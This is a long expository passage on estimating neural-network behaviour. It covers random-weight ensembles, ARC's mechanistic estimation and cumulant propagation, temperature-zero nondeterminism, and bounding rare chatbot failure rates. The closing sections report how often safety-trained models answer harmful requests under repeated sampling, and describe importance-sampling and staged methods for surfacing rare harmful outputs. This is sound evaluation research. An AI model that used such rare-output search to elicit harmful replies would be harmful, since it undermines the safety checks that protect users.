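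Dunbar and Aaronson propose these networks as a test case for a precise version of ARC's no-coincidence principle. When outputs are nearly independent, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if no input in a large set gave an output whose numbers were all negative. They ask whether every network with this property has a short explanation for it that a computer can check.

### Averages over inputs and averages over weights

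The Gaussian-process results hold the input fixed and let the weights vary, so they describe the ensemble and not any particular network. A particular network can differ greatly from the ensemble, even with only one hidden ReLU layer.

Suppose the network has n inputs and n hidden neurons, and consider a single output. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and each input is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

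1. A hidden neuron first computes z, the sum of the inputs times its weights. With the weights fixed and the inputs random, z is normal with mean 0, and its variance is the sum of the n squared weights. This is close to n × 2/n = 2.
2. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of ReLU(z) is s/√(2π). Here s is about √2, so the average is about 1/√π ≈ 0.56.
3. The output is the sum of the n values of ReLU(z), each multiplied by an outgoing weight v. The network's own average output over all inputs is therefore about 0.56 times the sum of the n outgoing weights.
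4. Across the ensemble, each v has mean 0 and variance 2/n. So the network's own average has mean 0 and variance n × 2/n × 1/π = 2/π. Its standard deviation is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

The all-weights average is 0, but the fixed-weights average of a particular network is typically about 0.8 above or below it. Only about one network in ten has an average within 0.1 of zero. Making the network wider doesn't shrink this gap, because n cancels in the last step. ReLU never gives a negative number, so every hidden neuron has a positive average, and any imbalance among the outgoing weights affects the output for every input.

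The same happens with probabilities. Let F be the property of producing a positive output. In the ensemble, F has probability 1/2 for any nonzero input, since reversing the signs of the outgoing weights reverses the sign of the output. Within a single wide network, the output varies from input to input around the network's own average, with a standard deviation of about 1.17. About 75% of inputs give a positive output if that average is 0.8, and about 25% do if it is −0.8. Only about one network in seven gives a positive output for between 45% and 55% of inputs.

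Subtracting 0.56, the neurons' approximate average, from every ReLU output in the hidden layer leaves the all-weights average at 0 but reduces the standard deviation of a network's own average to 1/√(πn), which is about 0.035 when n is 256. Almost every network in this ensemble gives a positive output for close to half its inputs. The ensemble probability of F is 1/2 with or without the subtraction, so it does not distinguish this ensemble, where 1/2 describes nearly every network, from the original, where it describes few.

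### When an ensemble figure applies to one network

Reasoning from an ensemble to one of its members is a form of direct inference. It lets us conclude how a particular network behaves across inputs if the behavior is nearly the same throughout the ensemble and we know nothing that distinguishes this network from the others. A newly drawn network with the shifted ReLU meets both conditions, so we can conclude, without running it, that about half its outputs are positive.

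With ordinary ReLU, 1/2 is still a reasonable credence that one untested input will give a positive output, but it isn't a good estimate of the network's share of positive outputs. After one positive output, the probability that another random input also gives one rises to about 60%, because the network's own average is now more likely to be above zero. After a thousand test inputs, the observed share is a far better estimate of the network's share than the ensemble's 1/2. Other features of these networks do concentrate, such as the standard deviation within a network, which is close to 1.17 for almost all wide networks in the ensemble.

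Training makes a network exceptional because it changes the weights so that the network will do certain things. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a small language model, at random from its own starting distribution. They counted any network in a region around the trained weights whose predictions were nearly the same, and estimated the chance at 1 in 10^360,000,000. The true chance of getting the same behavior is higher, since the region leaves out distant weight settings that work equally well, such as those that only reorder the neurons. Even so, the proportion of networks in the starting ensemble that behave a certain way is no guide to what this model does.

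A natural remedy is to use a narrower ensemble, made up only of the random networks that happen to fit the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, networks that generalize well simply take up most of this ensemble, and training finds them for that reason. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on small image classifiers whose weights were all either 1 or −1. One had 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks. The researchers used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This let them estimate how the networks that label every training image correctly are distributed over different levels of test accuracy. For handwritten digits, the results for that classifier were:

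| Training images | Most common accuracy among random networks that fit them | Average accuracy after training by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The random networks cluster tightly around the figures in the middle column, so the ensemble meets the requirement of uniform behavior. But with 30 training images, we can't infer that a trained network gets about 28.5% of new digits right. Knowing that gradient descent found the network is a defeater for that inference, even though the network fits the same data as the random ones. The gap between trained and random networks narrows as the training set grows, here and in most of the other cases Pakman and colleagues tried. They caution that their networks differ from ordinary ones, whose weights vary continuously, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a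 modern language model.

The closest ensemble is the set of networks that the same training recipe produces from different random starting weights. Whether the distribution of starting weights still matters after training depends on the recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent in small steps, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every group labeled more than 99.5% of the training images correctly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. With a well-tuned recipe that used larger steps and kept the weights from growing too large, the spread vanished and accuracy was 94.2%. An expected accuracy therefore needs to be quoted with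 the size of the starting weights for plain gradient descent, but not for the well-tuned recipe.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to use random ensembles to study trained networks in another way. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes random networks as the "base case" for studying trained ones, since a newly drawn network has no structure that an explanation must identify. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random part. The ensemble would then contain only networks that share the structured part, so our knowledge of training's effects would no longer distinguish the actual network from the others. They leave the details to future work, and expect that finding this structure will probably require a record of how the weights changed during training.

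## One particular network on random inputs: estimating a proportion from the weights

When a network's weights are fixed and only its input is random, the probability that it does F is the share of inputs for which it does F, with more likely inputs counting more. This share is easy to work out for the toy network with a single weight. A network with 327,680 weights also has a definite share, but calculating it exactly would take far too long. People usually estimate it by running the network on a sample of random inputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying to estimate it from the weights instead.

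### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a circuit small enough to check by hand. It takes three bits, passes them through a few logic gates and outputs one bit. The last gate is an XOR gate, which receives one bit from each of two AND gates and outputs 1 when those bits differ. The task is to find the share of the eight possible inputs for which the circuit outputs 1.

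A quick method is to go through the circuit gate by gate, assuming each gate's inputs are independent. Each input bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If the two bits entering an AND gate are 1 with probabilities p and q, its output is 1 with probability pq. For an OR gate, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). In this circuit, the method gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of the AND gates does, so the estimate for the whole circuit is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

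The true share is 2/8, because only the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 give an output of 1. The two AND gates share an input, so they tend to be 1 or 0 together. They differ for only two of the eight inputs, while independent gates with the same probabilities would differ nearly half the time. In the extreme case, an XOR gate receives the same bit twice and always outputs 0, but the method gives it a probability of 1/2 of outputting 1.

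Trying all eight inputs is easy, but a circuit with 256 input bits has 2²⁵⁶ inputs, too many to try. Random sampling still works well if the share of inputs that output 1 is around 0.47 or 0.25. It fails for very small shares, since telling a share of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Reasoning about the gates can sometimes give an estimate quickly in such cases. Suppose someone proves that the output is 1 only when 256 intermediate bits are all 1, and each of these bits is 1 half the time and seems unrelated to the others. The estimate is then 2⁻²⁵⁶. If two of the bits are later shown to be almost always equal, the estimate roughly doubles.

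### Cumulant propagation

The obvious way to improve the gate-by-gate method is to track correlations between the values in the circuit. Suppose a circuit computes (a + b)(1 + b), where a and b are drawn independently from a standard bell curve. If we track only averages, the first factor has average 0 and the second has average 1, so we estimate that the product has average 0. Its true average is 1, because the expanded product includes b², whose average is 1, and the other terms average 0.

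We can fix this by also tracking covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance of b with itself is 1, so the covariance of a + b and 1 + b is also 1. Adding this to the product of their averages, 0 × 1, gives the right answer, 1.

Covariances don't capture every connection. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each is scored as 1 or −1, and a third number is the product of the two scores. Any two of the three numbers have a covariance of zero, yet the product of all three is always 1. Cumulants extend averages and covariances to cover such cases. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its average, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures the part of a three-way connection that averages and covariances leave out, and so on for higher orders. If quantities follow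 a joint bell curve, all their cumulants above the second order are zero.

Cumulant propagation carries a list of cumulants through a computation and treats the ones it doesn't track as zero. For a neural network with random inputs, Wu and colleagues use a version with these steps:

1. Choose the highest order, K, to track.
2. List the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and come from a standard bell curve, each has variance 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
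3. At each table of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the numbers going in. This step adds no error of its own.
4. At each activation function, approximate the function by a polynomial that fits well over the neuron's usual range of values. A formula then gives the cumulants of the result as a long sum, of which the algorithm keeps only the leading terms.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer, and return the averages of the final outputs.

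The algorithm never runs an input through the network.

A tiny network with two inputs, x and y, shows where the error comes from. Its two hidden ReLU neurons receive 3x + 4y and x. These values have standard deviations of 5 and 1, so after ReLU their averages are 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99 and 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. If the next layer subtracts twice the second output from the first, the result averages exactly 3/√(2π) ≈ 1.20.

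If another ReLU follows, its average output depends on the whole distribution of the difference, not just on the difference's average. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation (about 2.51) would give an average of 1.71 after the ReLU, but the true average is 1.42. The bell curve fits badly because the difference is exactly zero whenever both hidden neurons output zero, which happens for 35% of inputs. In a layer that adds up hundreds of neurons, the sums are usually much closer to a bell curve, and higher-order cumulants can correct for some of the remaining mismatch.

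Treating untracked cumulants as zero can also give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. If the algorithm doesn't track the covariance of X with Z and treats it as zero, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. A more sensible guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to make such guesses for higher-order cumulants, so cumulant propagation did not meet all six of their conditions for a heuristic estimator.

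### Cumulants against samples

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues showed that cumulant propagation can beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. For a chosen tolerance ε, their algorithm has to estimate a particular network's average output with a mean squared error of about ε².

Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs to do this. In a network of width n, running one input takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total time grows as n²/ε². The paper's two main theorems are about cumulant propagation in networks with a fixed number of layers. Under the first, the basic algorithm achieves the same error in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. Under the second, if ε² is no larger than about 1/n², a version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time of order n/ε², which is less than sampling by a factor of n.

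For the network with width 256 and an ε of 0.001, sampling takes a million runs of 327,680 multiplications each, or about 330 billion multiplications. A 256-fold saving would reduce this to about 1.3 billion. But the theorems ignore constant factors, which can be large and which grow with the number of layers.

The basic algorithm only matches sampling, because tracking cumulants of one more order has about the same effect as taking n times as many samples. Each divides the mean squared error by about n and multiplies the time by about n.

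These results depend on treating a neuron's variance separately from its covariances with other neurons. In a wide random network, the covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the terms that the algorithm drops become negligible as the width n grows. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink with n, so dropping terms there would cause an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms more carefully, and for odd K they also track one extra total from the next order up. When they removed both refinements, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

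They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers and widths of up to 256. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion (2³⁴) inputs. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers. For four hidden layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and sometimes higher. For eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm often loses to sampling because nobody has optimized the code.

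The advantage is greatest for rare outputs. In one experiment, the researchers changed the last activation function to output 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a 1. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. When the true probability is about one in 570,000, a sample of that size will contain no 1s about 99% of the time. The algorithm's typical error for such probabilities was less than 30% of the true value.

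### An ensemble in the guarantee

The algorithm estimates an average over random inputs for a network with fixed weights, but the theorems limit its error only on average over networks with randomly drawn weights. If the mean squared error across these networks is ε², at most 1% of them can have a squared error above 100ε². The theorems don't identify which networks those are, so they can't rule out a large error for the one at hand.

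Sampling has a stronger guarantee than cumulant propagation. For any network, even one an adversary designed, the mean squared error of an estimate from N random samples is the variance of the output divided by N. Only the inputs have to be random, just as only the bases have to be random in the Miller–Rabin test. The guarantee for cumulant propagation is more like the average-case bound for random numbers that pass that test. The bank couldn't use that bound for a number from a stranger.

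Relying on the algorithm's estimate for one network is therefore another direct inference from the random-weight ensemble, and training undercuts that inference. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order connections much more important, and the algorithm drops those connections.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers the error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, so a deeper network would have to be wider to give the same accuracy. They don't know whether any such method can match sampling for random networks that are very deep, or for narrow ones when ε is very small. Their theorems cover only polynomial activation functions, although they expect the results to extend to others such as ReLU.

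The inputs in the paper come from a bell curve, whereas the photographs or questions that people give a network follow no known formula. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview on ARC's website, suggests using real examples to learn about the distribution of inputs while still working out the network's behavior from its weights. Suppose the toy network's inputs come from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown center, and 100 observed inputs have an average of 0.1. With a weight of 0.5, the output exceeds 1 when the input exceeds 2, which has a probability of about 0.029 if the curve is centered on 0.1. The typical error of this estimate is about 0.007, compared with 0.017 for counting how many of the 100 inputs are above 2. The improvement depends on the inputs really following a bell curve. If they don't, the calculated estimate can stay wrong however many examples we collect,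 while the count will approach the true proportion.

### The matching sampling principle

Understanding a network's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed to estimate a probability. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program that checks a model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one random input in a million. Someone who can tell from the structure that the conditions are independent can multiply the three rates to get an alarm probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the rates separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing one alarm would take about 10¹⁸.

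ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, with the right information about a network's structure, an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. It refers to the following things:

- The network has an architecture and a particular setting of its weights.
- The explanation is a description of the network's structure, no longer than roughly the list of weights. It can be in a formal language that no human could follow.
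- The context is a part of the input that someone chooses at random after the explanation is complete. The task is to estimate the network's average output over the rest of the input.
- The tolerance, ε, determines how much time the estimator has and how accurate it must be.

According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that works for every setting of the weights, given a suitable explanation. For any ε, the estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error, averaged over contexts, is no greater than that of sampling with that many runs. The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure, though ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

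The context prevents an explanation from just stating the right answer, such as "the average output is 0.42", for the estimator to repeat. If the context is 40 bits long, there are about a trillion contexts with possibly different averages, far too many to list in an explanation the length of 327,680 weights.

The result for random networks is a special case in which the whole list of weights is the context and there is no explanation, so the average over contexts is the average over random networks.

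ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have little structure for an estimator to use. It expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Wu and colleagues call a closely related conjecture bold. If it is true, someone with a record of how two chess networks were trained could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play.

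In practice, someone has to find the explanation, so ARC also proposes a version in which one algorithm trains the network while another tracks the training and builds the explanation in about the same amount of time. The error in this version is an average over both contexts and the random choices made during training, so it again involves the ensemble of networks that one training recipe can produce.

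### A hundred inputs that all return 1

Mechanistic estimation and sampling can give very different estimates of a network's average output. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0 but reveals nothing else about the network's structure. Someone runs the network on a hundred inputs, and it returns 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs.

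The sampler assumes that the hundred inputs are representative of the rest, which is reasonable if they were drawn at random. A network that returned 1 for 95% of inputs and 0 for the others would return 1 for all hundred only about 0.6% of the time. Pollock relies on this kind of statistical induction to find nomic probabilities.

The mechanistic estimator instead keeps 0 as its estimate for the average of the remaining outputs, based on the explanation. It adds the hundred known outputs to the total but doesn't use them to predict the outputs on other inputs. Its estimate would be 1 only if it were given an explanation of why the network always returns 1. ARC believes such an explanation would exist.

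The figure 0.0001 would be absurd as a credence about the next output, and anyone betting on that output should use the sampler's estimate. Christiano and colleagues accept that a thousand random checks are much more convincing than a heuristic argument. But a sample doesn't reveal why the network returns 1, or whether some rare kind of input would make it do something else. The mechanistic figure is better understood as the part of the average that the explanation and the checked cases account for. A large gap between this figure and the sampler's suggests that the explanation is missing something important.

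A program could choose its test inputs by a fixed formula that makes them look random. Christiano and colleagues point out that this would be no more explanatory than ordinary sampling, since it would still generalize from the cases it had checked. So the difference doesn't depend simply on whether the method uses random numbers.

Conversely, a mechanistic estimator can check randomly chosen cases. ARC's overview gives the example of scoring each whole number up to 2³⁰ as 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and the scores add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average score of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an average of 0 and presumes the scores are unrelated divides 40 by 2³⁰ instead and gets about 0.00000004.

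In this example, the mechanistic answer is probably better. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, while the average of a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. The same rule was badly wrong for the network that always returns 1, because the default assumption was false in that case.

### Whether a large deviation must have a reason

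The matching sampling principle requires an explanation to exist whenever the default estimate is badly wrong. ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, although a simple gate-by-gate argument gives 0.5. If the outputs were like independent coin tosses, the average over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so that kind of chance can't explain a difference of 0.01. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference, but a mechanistic estimator can account for it only by using an explanation of where it comes from.

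One possible source is that different gates use the same inputs, as in the three-input circuit. The explanation can then describe the connection. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output. Those bits have 1,024 combinations, and it wouldn't be surprising if only 49% of them gave a 1 by chance. The explanation would include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator would try the 1,024 combinations itself. If it had time for only 512, it would count the rest as half 1s and half 0s. This would be slightly more accurate than sampling, which is another reason that ARC sometimes expects only to match sampling's accuracy.

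The demand for a structural reason is ARC's no-coincidence principle again. The precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, is about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits is special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. In a random circuit, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. For n = 10 this is 1,024 inputs, and the probability that a random circuit is special is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

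The conjecture is that some efficient checking program accepts a fairly short explanation for every special circuit, but accepts no such explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The program may therefore accept explanations for a few circuits that aren't special. The conjecture is thus weaker than the claim that every special circuit has a short proof, which is probably too strong to be true. Dunbar and Aaronson's test case, described in the previous section, applies the same idea to wide random networks.

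A network selected for being unlucky is a difficult case. Suppose a program generates a million networks, each with 1,024 possible inputs and outputs as random as coin tosses, and keeps the one with the highest share of 1s, which will be about 0.58. The share is that high because the program searched a million networks, and nothing in this network's structure explains it, even though a single random network has only about a one-in-a-million chance of a share that high.

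ARC accepts that the explanation may include a claim that the network is an unlucky one, and that the estimator must use this claim without checking it. Checking it would take longer by a factor of about the number of weights, and ARC doubts that this is feasible for real networks.

This is a reasonable way to estimate the average, but it weakens the claim that every large deviation has a reason in the network's structure, because here the reason is in the network's history. It also makes the principle harder to refute, since people could attribute any deviation to unlucky selection. The version with a training algorithm is less open to this objection, because the program that builds the explanation has to detect the selection as it happens, and the explanations it builds must lead to accurate estimates on average over many training runs.

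Watching the training also helps with structure that cryptographic methods have hidden. ARC's overview concludes that examining finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, so it proposes recording each piece of structure as training adds it.

### Progress on trained networks

By mid-2026, ARC had only partial results for trained networks. One line of work concerns networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which the first table of weights is random and gradient descent trains the second. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and includes the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The output's cumulants are then infinite sums involving these coefficients. In 2025 the researchers could approximate the sums by brute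 force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and they were still looking for a more efficient method for other cases.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They ran gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the loss instead of sampling inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network's weights stopped being random.

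ARC hopes to handle trained networks in general by giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order connections to track, and updating this advice after every step of training. The advice might specify a narrower ensemble of the kind described in the previous section, with the trained network as a typical member. ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated. For example, if a network begins by applying a function to its weights that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, the useful structure may be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

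Even very small trained networks are difficult to understand fully. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks and offered as challenging test cases. Research on random networks also continues, and ARC has started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for them.

ARC's overview, whose author doesn't speak for the whole organization, says that the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves identifying structure and using it in an estimate. He thinks good examples in simple models of computation would be a major success, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

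## A trained language model and a failure not yet seen

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot fails once in a million uses, where a failure means helping with a request that it should refuse. Nobody can yet deduce such a figure from the weights of a large trained network, so it has to come from testing. The figure describes one model with fixed weights, so it can't be a proportion of possible networks. Only the prompt and the random numbers that the program draws while writing the reply vary from one use to the next. The claim is easy to misread because a language model also computes probabilities for its possible next words, which are not failure rates.

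### How a chatbot picks its words

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-service program that chooses among four next steps. Before applying softmax, the program divides every score by a setting called the temperature, which controls how far the highest score dominates.

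| Next step | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A pseudorandom number generator then produces a number between 0 and 1, which determines the choice. At temperature 1, the model looks up the order if the number is below 0.637, escalates the case if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. The generator is also deterministic, so it produces the same numbers from the same seed. At temperature zero, the program doesn't use the generator and always takes the token with the highest score.

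The 0.019 for denying the request is therefore a fixed output of the network, like the label of a photograph. The same conversation gives the same 0.019 every time, apart from rounding. The generator then turns it into the proportion of draws that lead to a denial.

The chatbot's failure rate is a different quantity, the share of all prompt-seed pairs that lead to a failure, with common prompts counting for more. As with the randomized and deterministic programs that both erred 1% of the time, a rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt fails with one seed in a million, or that one prompt in a million fails with every seed.

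Real models have many prompts that fail with only a few seeds. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, without trying to bypass the training. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

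### A thousand runs at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a language model makes no random draw, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which it did not. The researchers asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

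The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the fastest order for its sums depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that the resulting differences in the last digits can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal. After that, the replies can diverge completely.

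The effect is irregular. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt got the same reply alone and in batches of 32 and 128 copies, but a different reply in a batch of 8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that replies at temperature zero also vary with the type and number of processors.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 with the new operations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version, which also lets users fix the seed at temperatures above zero.

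The server is still deterministic. Its output is fixed given all the requests it is handling at that moment, and one user's prompt is only part of that input. The 8 in 1,000 is a proportion of the conditions on the server during the experiment. An engineer who receives a report of a rare failure may therefore be unable to reproduce it, even with the exact prompt and seed.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

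Suppose the company draws 10,000 prompts at random from those people send, runs each one once, and sees no failures. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so this probability is 5% when p is about 3/10,000. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

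For 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.0003, or about 300 failures in a million uses. Supporting the company's claim of one failure in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a failure.

The bound holds for any network because it relies only on how the company tests. The prompts must be independent draws from the population that the claim is about. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 100 questions, and all the rewordings of a question pass or fail together, the company has only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to 0.03. The company must also recognize failures. If the program that checks the replies misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 0.0006.

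The tested model must be the one that people will use, with the same settings. If the company found some failures, retrained the model, and reran the same 10,000 prompts, a clean result might only show that retraining had fixed the failures on those prompts. The ratio between two models' failure rates also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models under a strict definition, which counts only harmful replies, and under broader ones that also count other replies that aren't refusals, or count gibberish.

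The 95% is a property of the test, not a credence. If the true failure rate is above the bound, at most 5% of such tests find no failures. As with the primality test, the share of passing chatbots whose true rate is above the bound also depends on how common such chatbots were before testing.

### Estimating rates too small for ordinary testing

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton looked for methods that need far fewer tests. They used language models with one, two and four layers at temperature zero, and treated one particular next token as the failure. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random English words or pieces of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each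 method could then use about 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens.

One approach is importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate. Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt starts with two particular words, each with an independent probability of 1/1,000. The failure rate is then one in a million. If a tester instead draws each word with probability 1/2, a quarter of the prompts fail. Each failing prompt is now 250,000 times as common as before, so the tester counts it as 1/250,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 1/4 × 1/250,000, or one in a million.

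For real models, nobody knows in advance which tokens to favor. One of the two importance sampling methods estimates how much each token raises the target's score and makes the tokens that raise it most more likely, independently at each position. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts that tends toward those with a high target score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

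The other approach extrapolates from the numbers inside the model, known as activations. Its best version splits the final activations for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A shortcut based on sorting avoids checking each one individually.

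Wu and Hilton score an estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the averages over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
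| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its best average error is about as large as if every estimate were ten times too high. It also has to find prompts that cause the failure. If a model's output were the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, finding them would be hopeless, while the presumption of independence would immediately give a good estimate. That is one reason the researchers are still interested in extrapolation.

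*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that the scores in this comparison overstate how well the methods work. Many of the raw estimates were zero, for which the score is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, six stages that each keep one case in ten reach an event with a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token and generates new ones near them. In models with one and four layers, this was more accurate than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much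 more heavily, recombining could do better because it tends to overestimate. A cautious auditor might therefore prefer recombining, but could also use the staged method and set a stricter limit on the acceptable rate.

All these experiments concern a single token from a small model, and in most of the prompts each token is independent of the others. The failures that worry developers usually involve long replies or a series of actions.

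### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A prompt can be dangerous even if every reply in the test was harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability, over the model's random draws, that each test prompt produces a certain behavior. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts.

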